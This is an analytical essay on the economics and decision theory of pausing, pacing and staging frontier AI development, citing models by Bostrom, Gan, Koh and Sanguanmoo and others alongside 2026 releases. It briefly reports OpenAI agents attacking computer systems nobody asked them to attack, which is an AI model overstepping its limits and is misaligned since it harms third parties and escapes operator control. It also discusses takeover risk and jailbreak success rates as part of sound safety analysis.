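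### Sunstein's irreversible-harm principle

Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle but has proposed a narrower one that draws on this theory. Under his irreversible-harm principle, regulators who face an irreversible harm and lack information about its size and likelihood should accept some expense now to keep open the option of preventing it later. For example, they might temporarily halt logging while biologists survey the forest.

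This is a clear improvement on a principle that forbids every risk, because a regulator can decide that keeping an option open isn't worth what must be given up for it. The option's value depends on what people will learn. If the biologists will know no more after the survey than before, the temporary halt has no option value, and the regulator has to weigh the losses from logging in the ordinary way.

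Every loss is permanent in the trivial sense that nobody can relive the past, so a more useful measure of irreversibility is the cost of undoing the damage. If the developer could repair all the damage from a defect for 200, the perfect test would be worth only 0.095 instead of 4.995. Irreversibility is then a matter of degree, and the regulator should pay more for the option as repair becomes more expensive.

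Applying the principle to only one side of a decision would repeat the fault Sunstein found in the strong version. When both sides risk irreversible harm, regulators have to compare the two option values, as in the scrubber calculation.

Lack of information about likelihood is the hardest part of the principle to apply, because the option's value depends partly on the probability of harm. Over the safety team's range of 1 to 5 in 10,000, the perfect test is worth about 1 to 5. A delay that adds a loss of 2 is therefore well worthwhile at the top of that range but not at the bottom. If staging is impossible, a developer who follows Gamma-minimax would accept the delay, since it reduces the worst expected loss from 5 to 2.005.

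## When pausing AI development reduces the risk

In the developer's table, the pause carries a loss of 10 and removes all the danger. That simplification is reasonable for one system that engineers can inspect and repair, but it greatly overstates what a pause in AI development as a whole would achieve, because some of the danger comes from models already in use and some from models not yet built.

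### What a pause stops

Pausing AI development stops step hazard, the danger added by each advance in capability, because nobody knows how a stronger model will behave until it exists. A pause doesn't stop state hazard, which accrues with the time spent at a capability level, since a model in use could do harm on any given day.

A pause only postpones the step hazard, the risk that comes with making an advance, since developers still have to make the same advance when the pause ends. Suppose an advance has a 2% chance of causing a disaster and the models already in use have a 0.1% chance per month of causing one. If nobody learns anything during a year's pause, the total risk up to and including the advance rises from 2% to about 3.2%. If safety research during the year cuts the risk of the advance to 0.5%, the total falls to about 1.7%.

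### When to stop waiting

Even when the research is going well, there comes a point at which more waiting does more harm than good. Suppose that launching a very powerful AI system today would kill everyone with probability $p_0$, and that safety work lowers this risk at a steady rate $k$:

$$p(t)=p_0e^{-kt}$$

People also die of other things while they wait. If the yearly hazard from everything else is $m$, someone alive today survives both the wait and the launch with probability

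$$e^{-mt}\big(1-p(t)\big)$$

Waiting a little longer removes launch risk at the rate $kp$. It also adds background risk at the rate $m(1-p)$, since a death during the wait makes a difference only to people who would have survived the launch. The two rates are equal when

$$p=\frac{m}{m+k}$$

People should stop waiting when the remaining risk has fallen to that level. With $m$ at 2.5% a year and $k$ at 50% a year (which removes about 39% of the risk in the first year), the level is 4.8%. If the risk starts at 20%, it takes nearly three years to fall that far, and waiting that long raises the chance of surviving from 80% to about 89%.

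Faster safety research can lengthen or shorten the wait. If $k$ is only 10%, the stopping level is 20%, so there is no reason to wait. If $k$ is 500%, the stopping level is 0.5%, but researchers reach it in about nine months. With these figures for $m$ and $p_0$, the longest wait is just over three years, when $k$ is a little under 30%.

The rule is based only on whether people survive, not on how long or how well they live before or after the launch. It also assumes that $k$ is known and constant, that no test results arrive during the pause, that no rival launches first, and that someone can end the pause on the right day.

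The choice of $m$ in the rule also depends on whose survival matters, and much of the argument about pausing is about that choice. The 2.5% is one in 40, the constant yearly death rate at which people now alive would live another 40 years on average. Someone who cares mainly about whether humanity survives would instead use the yearly chance that something other than AI destroys civilisation. If that chance were 0.1%, the stopping level would be 0.2% and the wait just over nine years.

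### Bostrom's case for a short, late pause

The philosopher Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, uses the larger $m$. He begins with a choice between launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) at once and never launching it. Without it, he gives people now alive another 40 years on average. With it, he supposes that medicine could keep everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which works out at about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability $x$ of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

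$$(1-x)\times1{,}400>40$$

or when $x$ is below about 97%. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that is otherwise fatal, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette.

The cut-off depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the cut-off would be 33%. It also depends on treating 1,400 years as 35 times as good as 40. In later models, Bostrom instead assumes that extra years gradually lose value, but he uses a mild version of this assumption, which would lower the cut-off in the simple choice only to about 93%.

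Adding up life-years can also favour outcomes that hardly anyone would call a success. Bostrom notes that $x$ could also stand for the share of the population that dies. The inequality then favours a launch certain to kill 96% of people, as long as everyone else lives for 1,400 years, because 4% of 1,400 is 56.

His timing model is more useful, because it allows for waiting. It is the rule above with life-years in place of survival, and Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder as an earlier version. If $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best delay is

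$$t^*=\frac1k\ln\!\left(\frac{p_0\,(m_0+k)}{m_0-m_1}\right)$$

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. These are the delays in years for a range of cases:

| Initial risk | 5% of risk removed each year | 20% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 3.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 8.8 | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
| 80% | 18.0 | 9.4 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

A long wait before launch is best only when the initial risk is high and safety work is slow. Discounting future years at 3% makes the best wait longer, and assuming that life will be much better after launch makes it shorter.

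Bostrom then drops the assumption that safety improves at a constant rate. Before anyone has built the dangerous system, researchers have to study weaker ones. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it in their research, so he expects rapid safety progress for weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns. In many of these cases, the best plan is to pause for a few months or years after the system exists and before wide deployment. In some, it is even worth hurrying through the earlier period to reach that point sooner, an approach Bostrom summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

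He also adds safety tests, and a system fails each one with a probability equal to its true risk. The best plan is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing, rather than to fix a launch date in advance. This is another form of the value of waiting to learn.

Bostrom doesn't recommend any policy, partly because real pauses can go wrong in ways his models omit. A pause that comes too early may look pointless and make people less willing to pause later. Research may move to military programmes or less careful countries. Chips and algorithms may keep improving, so that progress is explosive when the pause ends. A temporary halt may become permanent if each new group of officials has its own reasons to wait longer. These are all plausible, but he doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, and a list of possible harms is no better an argument against pausing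 than for it.

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects most strongly to Bostrom's decision to consider only people now alive. Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves other views for future work. Haggstrom thinks this lets Bostrom deny responsibility for conclusions that policymakers may take literally. Bostrom's own 2003 paper on delayed technology concluded that very long delays could be best if future generations count and the delay reduces the risk of extinction, so the conclusions that concern Haggstrom depend mostly on excluding future generations.

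Haggstrom's other objections would hold even if only living people mattered. Many of these people care about future generations, and few would accept a 20% chance of being killed for a chance of living to 1,000. He therefore wants consent from a solid majority of the world's population before anyone builds superintelligence. This is a strong objection to a company that plans to launch based on a life-expectancy calculation. Its implications are less clear for a patient who will die during a pause they never agreed to, though delaying a cure is at least a more familiar kind of policy choice than gambling with everyone's life.

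### Growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones modelled a similar gamble in 2024. As Bostrom summarises it, a planner decides how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. How long the planner should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption becomes less valuable as people consume more.

A stripped-down version shows why. Let $g$ be the growth rate while the AI runs, $\delta$ the yearly chance of extinction, and $u(c)$ the utility of consuming $c$ a year. The planner should stop the AI when

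$$\frac{u(c)}{c\,u'(c)}=\frac g\delta$$

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It rises as people get richer, because they gain less from extra income and lose more by dying. Suppose growth is 10% a year, the chance of extinction is 1% a year, and a year of life is initially worth five years' consumption. The planner should stop when a year of life is worth ten years' consumption. If risk aversion, the $\alpha$ in Weitzman's formula, is 1, that takes 50 years, over which the chance of extinction accumulates to 39%. If $\alpha$ is 2, it takes only six years, and the accumulated chance is about 6%.

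Jones also found that people should tolerate far more risk if AI reduces mortality. Extra consumption matters less to someone who is already rich, but a longer life adds what extinction would take away, which is years of life. Bostrom gets his 97% figure by taking this reasoning to its limit. A reader who expects AI mainly to make people richer should therefore stop at a much lower level of risk than one who expects it to cure ageing.

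### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

Both of these models treat the rate of safety progress as given. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) asks what a regulator can promise when nobody knows that rate. One promise is a risk ceiling, which caps the monthly hazard of catastrophe. The other is a development deadline, which limits how late each level of capability may arrive, because a rival might otherwise take the lead. In Gan's example, the limit is 12 months.

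His model follows an AI company from the point where AI fully automates software engineering to the point where it beats top experts at nearly everything. At full speed, the company devotes 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. Its computing power doubles every six months, and the whole period lasts 18 months. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both state and step hazard for every later model.

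Gan assumes that full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in an irreversible loss of control over AI. He takes this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, along with the 40% figure he uses to set how productive safety research is. He also cites much lower estimates, including a 25% chance of an AI takeover by 2100 from another forecasting group and medians of 5 to 10% from surveys of AI researchers. When he reran the model with 25%, 10% and 5%, the required productivity of safety research stayed the same, because he lowered the ceiling in proportion.

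The two promises can conflict. Without any safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model is 2.82 a month, which would mean a 94% chance of catastrophe within a month. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, about 57 times lower, so researchers have to halve the hazard nearly six times. If $h$ is the unprotected hazard, $c$ the ceiling, $s$ the fastest possible rate of learning and $a$ the true productivity of safety research as a share of the assumed one, the time needed is at least

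$$T\ge\frac{\ln(h/c)}{a\,s}$$

With $s$ at 0.236 a month and $a$ at 1, this takes about 17 months even if all compute goes to safety, and the deadline allows 30. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can meet both guarantees.

He also describes a plan that does keep them if productivity is at least 69% of the assumed level. For the first 12 months, the company puts all its compute into safety research. It then follows the original development path a year late. Compute has quadrupled by then, so capability research needs only an eighth of it instead of half, and the rest can go to safety. At 69% productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers get nothing for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of service. If the regulator could be sure that productivity was at least as high as assumed, about seven and a half months of learning would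 be enough, and customers would lose only 4.1%.

The ceiling alone would still allow a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than under full-speed development, if the hazard stayed at the maximum of 0.0492 a month for all 30 months. The plan does much better only because its hazard is far below the ceiling for most of the period.

### Pausing early or late

Gan's test for whether a short pause helps is another version of the timing rule. Let $A$ be the AI hazard still ahead, $w$ the monthly state hazard of standing still, and $\sigma$ the rate at which a month of research reduces later hazards. If the company afterwards continues as it would have done, a pause lowers the chance of catastrophe when

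$$\sigma A>w$$

At the start of the period, the left side is 0.119 and the right side is 0.002, so a pause is clearly worthwhile. Over time, the current model becomes more dangerous as capability rises, and less future hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce. As a result, by about month 16 of 18, a pause with the usual amount of safety research increases the risk.

This seems to contradict Bostrom, who wants the pause to come late. The disagreement is about how useful early safety research is. In Gan's basic case, everything learned from weak models still applies to strong ones, and a year's pause at the very start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If half the knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, and stronger models also triple the productivity of safety research, the best time to start the pause moves to month 9. Starting at once is still nearly as good, with a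 30% chance of catastrophe instead of 27%.

If the pause starts late, the company may also exceed the ceiling first, which happens in month 13 at full speed. Someone who expects the best research opportunities to come late therefore needs a reliable way to notice when the danger is getting close, and a company willing to stop at that moment.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down is harmful in most of Gan's cases. Cutting capability research to 7.7% of compute raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer at each dangerous level. One exception is a full year's pause at the start, which lowers the chance by 4.7 points because compute keeps growing and the company then passes through the dangerous levels faster. This benefit depends on Gan's assumption that step hazard rises only in proportion to speed. It could disappear if rapid catching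 up is more dangerous than that, as people who worry about a surge after a pause believe.

A company can also do more safety research without delaying advances in capability if it takes the extra compute from customers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), giving up services worth about two months of the period cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the danger is smaller to begin with. For the same loss of services, the best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the chance by less than one additional percentage point. A pause therefore has to be compared with taking compute from customers as well as with business as usual, just as the developer had to compare a pause with staging.

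All these percentages depend on the 75%, the 40% and a good deal of guesswork about how compute becomes knowledge. The algebra is a more dependable basis for concluding that we can't guarantee both a ceiling and a deadline without some evidence that safety research works. Nobody has yet measured how much hazard a month of that research removes.

### When a rival keeps going

A pause by one developer may let another go first. Suppose the pause gives a rival a 50% chance of releasing a similar system instead, with the same chance of a hidden defect. The pause then removes only half the danger, which doubles the threshold for pausing to 1 in 500. If the rival is careless and its system is twice as likely to be defective, the pause doesn't reduce the danger.

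A country that leads in AI can pause for only a limited time before a follower catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader's ideas. When the leader pauses, the follower has fewer new ideas to copy, so it needs 12 months to catch up instead of six. The leader therefore has more time than its lead suggests, but only if the follower is copying. A follower with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months.

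In the same model, some national rules make the leader's AI safer but the world more dangerous. A monthly risk ceiling slows the leader most at high levels of capability, when the follower can then catch up. Requiring the leader to reserve a minimum share of compute for customers and safety avoids this by spreading the delay over the whole period.

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, but each is tempted to advance in secret. Gan finds that an agreement can hold as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either side gains from the agreement. This becomes harder over time because compute keeps growing during the pause, so a cheat could reach the frozen frontier sooner, leaving the other side less time to respond. In his example, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to under six after two years. The agreement stops being sustainable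 at month 18.9, when catch-up time reaches 6.9 months. Joint safety research that each side can verify delays that point to month 25.5, and halving the cost of monitoring delays it to month 31.8. If monitoring costs twice as much, the agreement is unsustainable from the start.

The dates are only illustrative because they depend on assumed national payoffs. But they raise a difficulty for the AI Futures Project's longer-term plan, in which the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040. That pause would last nearly twice as long as the longest of these agreements. To sustain it, the countries would need much cheaper monitoring or a limit on the growth of compute.

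### The proposals of 2026

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* sets out four options for the US government:

- Stop all work on improving the most capable models, for example by making companies use all their compute to serve customers.
- Require minimum shares of compute for customers (perhaps 70%) and for safety research that companies have to publish (perhaps 25%).
- Let companies use only models that finished training some months earlier, perhaps nine, to automate AI research.
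- Cap each company's existential risk, perhaps at 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

The group sees the full stop as a stopgap and thinks the risk cap would be best if governments could carry it out well. Unlike a fixed compute rule, a cap rewards companies for using safer methods. It also puts most of the delay late in the process, when the group thinks time is most valuable. But a cap works only as well as the assessors judge risk, and companies would press them for low estimates. METR doubts whether current methods would detect a higher risk, which suggests that nobody could enforce a 1% cap with much confidence today.

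The AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. In its example, the United States could use that time to reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% and still stay ahead. The group is confident that strict pacing should begin by about the time AI can fully automate software engineering, but its members disagree about whether it should begin now.

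Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues for something milder in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He writes that pausing made little sense in 2023 because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them. He changed his mind because AI has begun to speed up AI research and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes placing outside evaluators in each company, getting companies in democratic countries to agree on common limits, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

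In November, Amodei (2026) again rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He also outlined a law that would include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait and is delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

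This kind of wait does much less harm than the pauses in Bostrom's models. At his death rate, postponing every benefit of a new model by 90 days would expose people to about a 0.6% chance of dying during the wait. But the wait applies only to building the next model, so patients and customers could use the new one straight away. The AI Futures Project sees a similar advantage in its nine-month lag, since the public would probably get each model before companies used it for their own AI research, and society would have time to react. However, a fixed wait doesn't guarantee that anyone will use the time well. If 14 days is too short to find a hidden fault, the wait delays development slightly while adding almost no safety.

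The sharpest opposition comes from David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, who asks why AI companies need Washington's permission to slow down (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*). They don't need it, as Anthropic's own delay shows. But a company that slows down alone gives up its lead, and Amodei points out that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support. Sacks's question fairly tests whether the companies are sincere, but it is a weak argument against a rule that applies to all of them.

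Sacks also alleges regulatory capture, meaning that large companies want rules that will hurt their smaller competitors more. *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026) reports an early version of this charge from September. After Amodei's second essay, Sacks objected that safety rules for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations would burden smaller developers, because the leading models use about 100 times as many (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). That is a good reason to raise the threshold, but it has little bearing on whether the leading companies should wait. Those companies' motives also don't affect whether the danger is real.

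In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Supporters of pacing mean different things by it. Dean Ball signed an open letter on the subject. In a comment that Mowshowitz quotes in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Ball says that he and most signatories he knows want a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today's rate". An agreement to pace that loosely might never involve a pause.

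### How likely the disaster has to be

If every hazard in Gan's test doubles, both sides of the inequality double, so whether a pause lowers the danger from AI doesn't depend on how large the danger is. The size of the danger does affect whether the reduction is worth what is lost by pausing.

Suppose a year's pause removes a share $e$ of a launch risk $p$, while people face a background hazard $m$. The pause improves their chance of survival when

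$$p>\frac{m}{m+e-me}$$

For people now alive, with $m$ at 2.5%, a pause that halves the risk is worthwhile if the risk is above about 5%. For someone concerned with the survival of humanity, with $m$ at 0.1%, the same pause is worthwhile if the risk is above 0.2%, or 1 in 500. Only the second argument relies on a small probability, and it is the one most like the developer's decision to pause at 1 in 1,000.

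The arguments for long or drastic measures mostly assume a high probability of disaster. In Bostrom's model, waiting more than five years is justified only if the initial risk is nearly 30% or more. The AI Futures Project uses a 75% risk to illustrate its case for using up the American lead. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban, think disaster is almost certain if anyone builds superintelligence. Amodei instead starts from misbehaviour that has already happened and considers what more capable agents would do if they behaved the same way.

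If the surveyed researchers are right that the risk is 5 to 10%, a year's pause that halves it is worthwhile even for people who care only about those now alive. A pause that removes only a tenth of the risk would be worthwhile to them only if the risk were above 20%. People who agree on the probability of disaster can therefore reasonably disagree about a pause if they differ on how much a year of safety research would achieve.

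## How to stage a release

In the developer's table, staging adds 3 to the loss and catches nine defects in ten. To stage an actual release, the developer also has to decide how many uses to allow before each check.

Suppose the system has had $N$ harmless uses so far. By the rule of three, the chance of harm per use is then at most about $3/N$, with 95% confidence. If each harmful event causes a loss of $l$, the next $m$ uses have an expected loss of at most $3ml/N$. A developer who is willing to risk an expected loss of $B$ in each stage can therefore add at most

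$$m=\frac{BN}{3l}$$

uses. Each clean stage multiplies the total number of uses by $1+B/(3l)$.

If $B$ is 300 and $l$ is 100, the release doubles at each stage and grows from a thousand uses to a million in ten stages. If $l$ is 10,000, the release grows by only 1% a stage and needs about 700 stages to cover the same range. At one stage a week, the first schedule takes ten weeks and the second takes more than thirteen years.

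The rule is stricter than the budget suggests, because a dangerous system seldom gets through many stages. If the true chance of harm per use is $q$, the chance of $N$ harmless uses is about $e^{-qN}$. The next stage then has an expected loss of $qml$, which equals $BqN/3$. Multiplying the two gives the stage's expected loss as seen from the start:

$$\frac{B}{3}\,qN\,e^{-qN}\le\frac{B}{3e}\approx 0.12B$$

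With a budget of 300, no stage has an expected loss above 37, whatever $q$ is, as long as the developer stops after the first harm.

### Harms that small steps can't limit

The loss of 10,000 in the developer's table could come from a hundred events that each cause a loss of 100, spread over a million uses. A developer who doubles the size of the release at each stage, and stops at the end of the first stage in which harm appears, would see about 1.5 harmful events on average, which reduces the expected loss from 10,000 to about 150.

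It could also come from one event that does all the damage. In that case, small steps don't reduce the chance of a first disaster. If $q$ is one in a million, the chance of at least one disaster in a million uses is 63%, whether there is one stage or 700. Staging can prevent only later disasters, which doesn't help if the first is irrecoverable. Each of the 700 stages stays within its budget, but the risks add up, as they did for the regulator who approved chemicals one at a time.

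The table's figure of 90% would be right if about 91% of possible defects caused many small harms and the rest caused a single large one. If the two kinds were equally likely, staging would remove only about 49% of the risk. It would then be the best choice only when the chance of a defect was between about 1 in 1,600 and 0.14%, instead of between 1 in 3,000 and 0.7%. (Staging can still help against a single disaster if near misses come first.)

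Harm also has to appear quickly. If it takes one extra stage to appear, the developer can count only the uses from before the latest stage. Total uses then grow in a Fibonacci sequence (1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 5,000, 8,000) and pass a million after fifteen stages instead of ten. A developer who overlooks the delay and keeps doubling will have launched another stage, twice as large, before the harm from the previous one appears.

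Finally, the harm has to be roughly proportional to use, or a clean record from a small group is weak evidence that a larger release is safe. Andrea Baronchelli, a complexity scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, says that testing AI agents one at a time can't always predict how they behave together, because the size of the group can change the outcome. For example, a problem that starts only when 100,000 agents interact would not appear in a release of 50,000.

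### Phased-release algorithms

Software companies routinely release updates in stages. Apple's App Store offers a fixed seven-day schedule, and Google Play lets developers set their own. *Balancing Risk and Reward* (Li, Mao and Bojinov, 2023) presents an algorithm that calculates each step from the results so far.

At each stage, the algorithm gives the new version to randomly chosen users and compares them with the rest. The loss is how much worse the new version makes some measured outcome, added up over everyone who received it. The company sets a budget for the whole release and a tolerance $\delta$, the chance of overspending it will accept. The algorithm divides the tolerance among the stages so that

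$$1-\prod_t(1-\Delta_t)\le\delta$$

where $\Delta_t$ is the chance of overspending allowed at stage $t$. If the company accepts a 5% chance over ten stages and divides it evenly, each stage gets about 0.51%.

The algorithm models the outcomes with and without the update as bell curves, and revises its estimates after each stage. It then finds the largest group for which the chance of exceeding the remaining budget is no more than $\Delta_t$. This only requires solving a quadratic equation, so the algorithm doesn't need to simulate rare events. If even the smallest group is too risky, nobody gets the update at that stage. If the update seems clearly beneficial, half the users get it, which makes the comparison most precise.

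Unlike the step-size rule, this method shares one budget across all stages, and good results can offset bad ones. Li and colleagues simulated releases with ten stages of 500 users and a 5% tolerance for exceeding the budget. The actual chance of exceeding it was about 1.2%, and it was similar for several kinds of outcome, including yes-or-no and moderately fat-tailed ones. The method failed when the update's effect got worse at every stage, because the earlier stages made the later ones look safer than they were.

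The company can also save part of the budget for later stages. Doing so made the release grow faster in simulations where an update started out harmful and then improved, as software often does when engineers fix it during a release. The researchers also compared their schedules with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, although they had to simulate the individual users' data. LinkedIn's data scientists had not set a budget, but their schedule roughly matched one the algorithm produced when it saved some of its budget.

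*Short-lived High-volume Multi-A(rmed)/B(andits) Testing* (2023) describes a method for releasing successful new versions to increasingly large groups of users. The method is meant to keep total loss low during the release, whereas most of the earlier methods the paper reviews were meant to estimate the effect of a change accurately.

These algorithms suit harms that are small and common enough to show up in an average, such as slower pages or lost sales. An AI developer could use one to limit the number of files an agent deletes by mistake. Relying on one to guard against a hidden catastrophic defect would be dangerous, because the defect has no effect on the average or the spread of the results until the disaster happens. Until then, the algorithm would expand the release at full speed.

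### Learning by waiting and learning by use

The step-size rule assumes that people learn about harm by using the system. Economists who study how fast society should adopt AI disagree about that assumption, so they give different advice.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy that can switch, one sector at a time, to a technology that grows faster but may cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that use the technology can't switch back. Society learns by waiting. With $\mu$ as the probability that there will be a disaster, and $\lambda$ as the rate at which it would arrive if there is one, each moment without a disaster lowers $\mu$:

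$$\frac{d\mu}{dt}=-\lambda\mu(1-\mu)$$

In their example, the probability $\mu$ starts at 20%, and the disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average. After 20 years without a disaster, $\mu$ falls to about 8%, and after 40 it falls to about 3%. Society should therefore adopt the technology slowly at first, beginning in the sectors where the damage would be smallest, and speed up later.

They also assume that half the sectors couldn't switch back and that the yearly damage would be one to five times a sector's output. If the new technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, full adoption takes about 40 years, and by their formula no sector should adopt for roughly the first 18. If it raises growth to 3.8%, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A better technology takes longer because the damage grows with its capabilities, and because the distant benefits become so large that a short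 delay hardly affects their total value.

These are illustrations, not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman say the true parameter values are very uncertain. The most important assumption here is that society learns nothing from using the technology that it wouldn't learn by waiting. They assume this mostly for simplicity, and accept that early adoption might speed up learning.

Gans (2024) changes that assumption in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. In his model, the chance of discovering a real harm in the first of two periods equals the share of the economy that has adopted the technology, so there is no chance of discovering it in that period if nobody adopts.

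Suppose full adoption brings a benefit $b$ of 1 per period and, if the technology is harmful, damage $d$ of 5. The second period counts 90% as much as the first, so $\delta$ is now a discount factor of 0.9. If a planner couldn't learn anything, adoption would be worthwhile only if the probability of harm was below 20%. If the planner can learn from use and reverse the decision, full adoption is worth

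$$b-\mu d+\delta(1-\mu)b$$

which is positive when $\mu$ is below 32%. At 30%, for instance, the planner expects to lose 0.5 in the first period and gain 0.63 in the second, since the technology will continue only if it proves harmless. The planner should therefore adopt it fully and at once, despite expecting a loss at first.

If nobody can reverse adoption, the prospect of learning pushes the planner towards partial adoption. At a 15% probability of harm, the planner should adopt the technology in about 73% of the economy rather than all of it. At 22%, the right share is about 44%, whereas a planner who couldn't learn would adopt nothing. Above about 23%, the planner should stay out completely. (Some formulas printed in Gans's draft don't follow from its payoffs, so these figures come from the payoffs themselves.)

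Gans is right that waiting is a poor way to learn about harms that appear only in use, such as AI's effect on how students study. But the damage in his model is proportional to adoption and can't exceed 5 per period. The case for faster adoption therefore depends on the same conditions as the step-size rule, and it doesn't apply to a first-period disaster that leaves no second period.

A regulator also has to get developers to follow the right schedule. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that taxing the expected damage isn't enough, because developers disagree about the risks and the regulator can't observe what each one believes. They propose that the regulator first choose between immediate release and a sandbox trial, then use the trial's results to decide whether to release the system to the public or withdraw it.

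### Adaptive speed limits

Even after a trial, the company usually knows more than the regulator. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) identify the greatest danger as what they call weak optimism. With each step that passes without a disaster, a company becomes just confident enough to continue, although society would prefer it to stop on the same evidence. A tax on each unit of development may not prevent this, and society's losses can be unlimited in the worst case. A hard quota prevents it by stopping development at a set level, however optimistic the company is.

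A fixed quota could also hold back a safe technology forever. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, therefore study a cap that changes over time, in a model where people learn both from scaling up a technology and from waiting. In each period, the cap is the level the regulator would choose if it ran the technology itself, using only its own information. The company can choose any level up to the cap.

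They assume that:

- the technology is either beneficial or harmful;
- nobody can reverse an increase in its level;
- the company knows at least as much as the regulator;
- the company cares less about harms than society does, or gains more from success.

Under these assumptions, they prove that no other policy has a better worst-case guarantee across everything the company might learn and all the preferences it might have.

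The proof first shows that no policy can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by running the technology itself, because the company may know nothing the regulator doesn't. It then shows that the speed limit always does at least that well. If the company stays at the cap, it does what the regulator would have done. If it goes slower, it must have a reason, such as bad news or the hope of learning more before it commits, and any such reason applies at least as strongly to society.

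Suppose the next increase would bring society a gain of 10 if the technology is beneficial and a loss of 100 if it is harmful, and the company gets all of the gain but bears only half of the loss. Society would hold back if the chance of harm were above 1 in 11, while the company would hold back only if it were above 1 in 6. So whenever the company holds back, society would want it to. Most of the proof shows that this still holds when the company also considers future choices, which Koh and Sanguanmoo do by reasoning backwards from the last period.

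They also prove that, if there are finitely many levels, the speed limit is the only policy that both has this guarantee and never gives the regulator a reason to replace it later. This matters for a staged release because companies will press for a higher cap once they have invested in reaching it.

This is a strong argument for capping how fast companies can scale up, but it doesn't determine what the cap should be. The regulator plans for the worst case only about the company's private knowledge and motives. It still averages over whether the technology is harmful, so if it starts with too low a probability of harm, it will set the cap too high. The guarantee also fails for a company that is more cautious than society, perhaps because it fears for its reputation, since a cap can't make a company scale up faster. A foreign rival can also ignore the cap.

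### Releases in 2026

AI companies have staged some releases since at least 2019, when OpenAI did so with its language model GPT-2. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was unusually good at hacking, so in April 2026 the company gave it only to selected organisations, to help them secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

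The first stage was useful mainly because it gave defenders a head start. Koh and Sanguanmoo include this kind of benefit in an extension of their model, where a harmful technology can become safe while people build protections against it. The stage was much less useful as a test of public misuse, because organisations chosen to defend software have little reason to attack anyone. Even if these organisations had used the AI model a million times without incident, the step-size rule would not have justified another million uses by the public, so the case for releasing Fable 5 had to rest on its safeguards.

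OpenAI faced a similar problem in August. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that, after internal tests, the company could not rule out that its next model had "critical" hacking abilities. OpenAI expanded its testing and paused internal work that didn't meet stricter security requirements. It later released the model as GPT-6 Astra, with new safeguards. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick the model into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor. Despite this large improvement, an attacker who made ten independent attempts at that rate would still have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. OpenAI also set stricter limits for accounts it considered high-risk, which amounts to staging the release by user instead of by date.

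In December, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that both models had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models had their safeguards switched off, faced no active defenders and had some extra access because of a setup error. The institute thought the result supported a "Critical" rating, so OpenAI had good reason not to treat its own inconclusive August tests as a pass.

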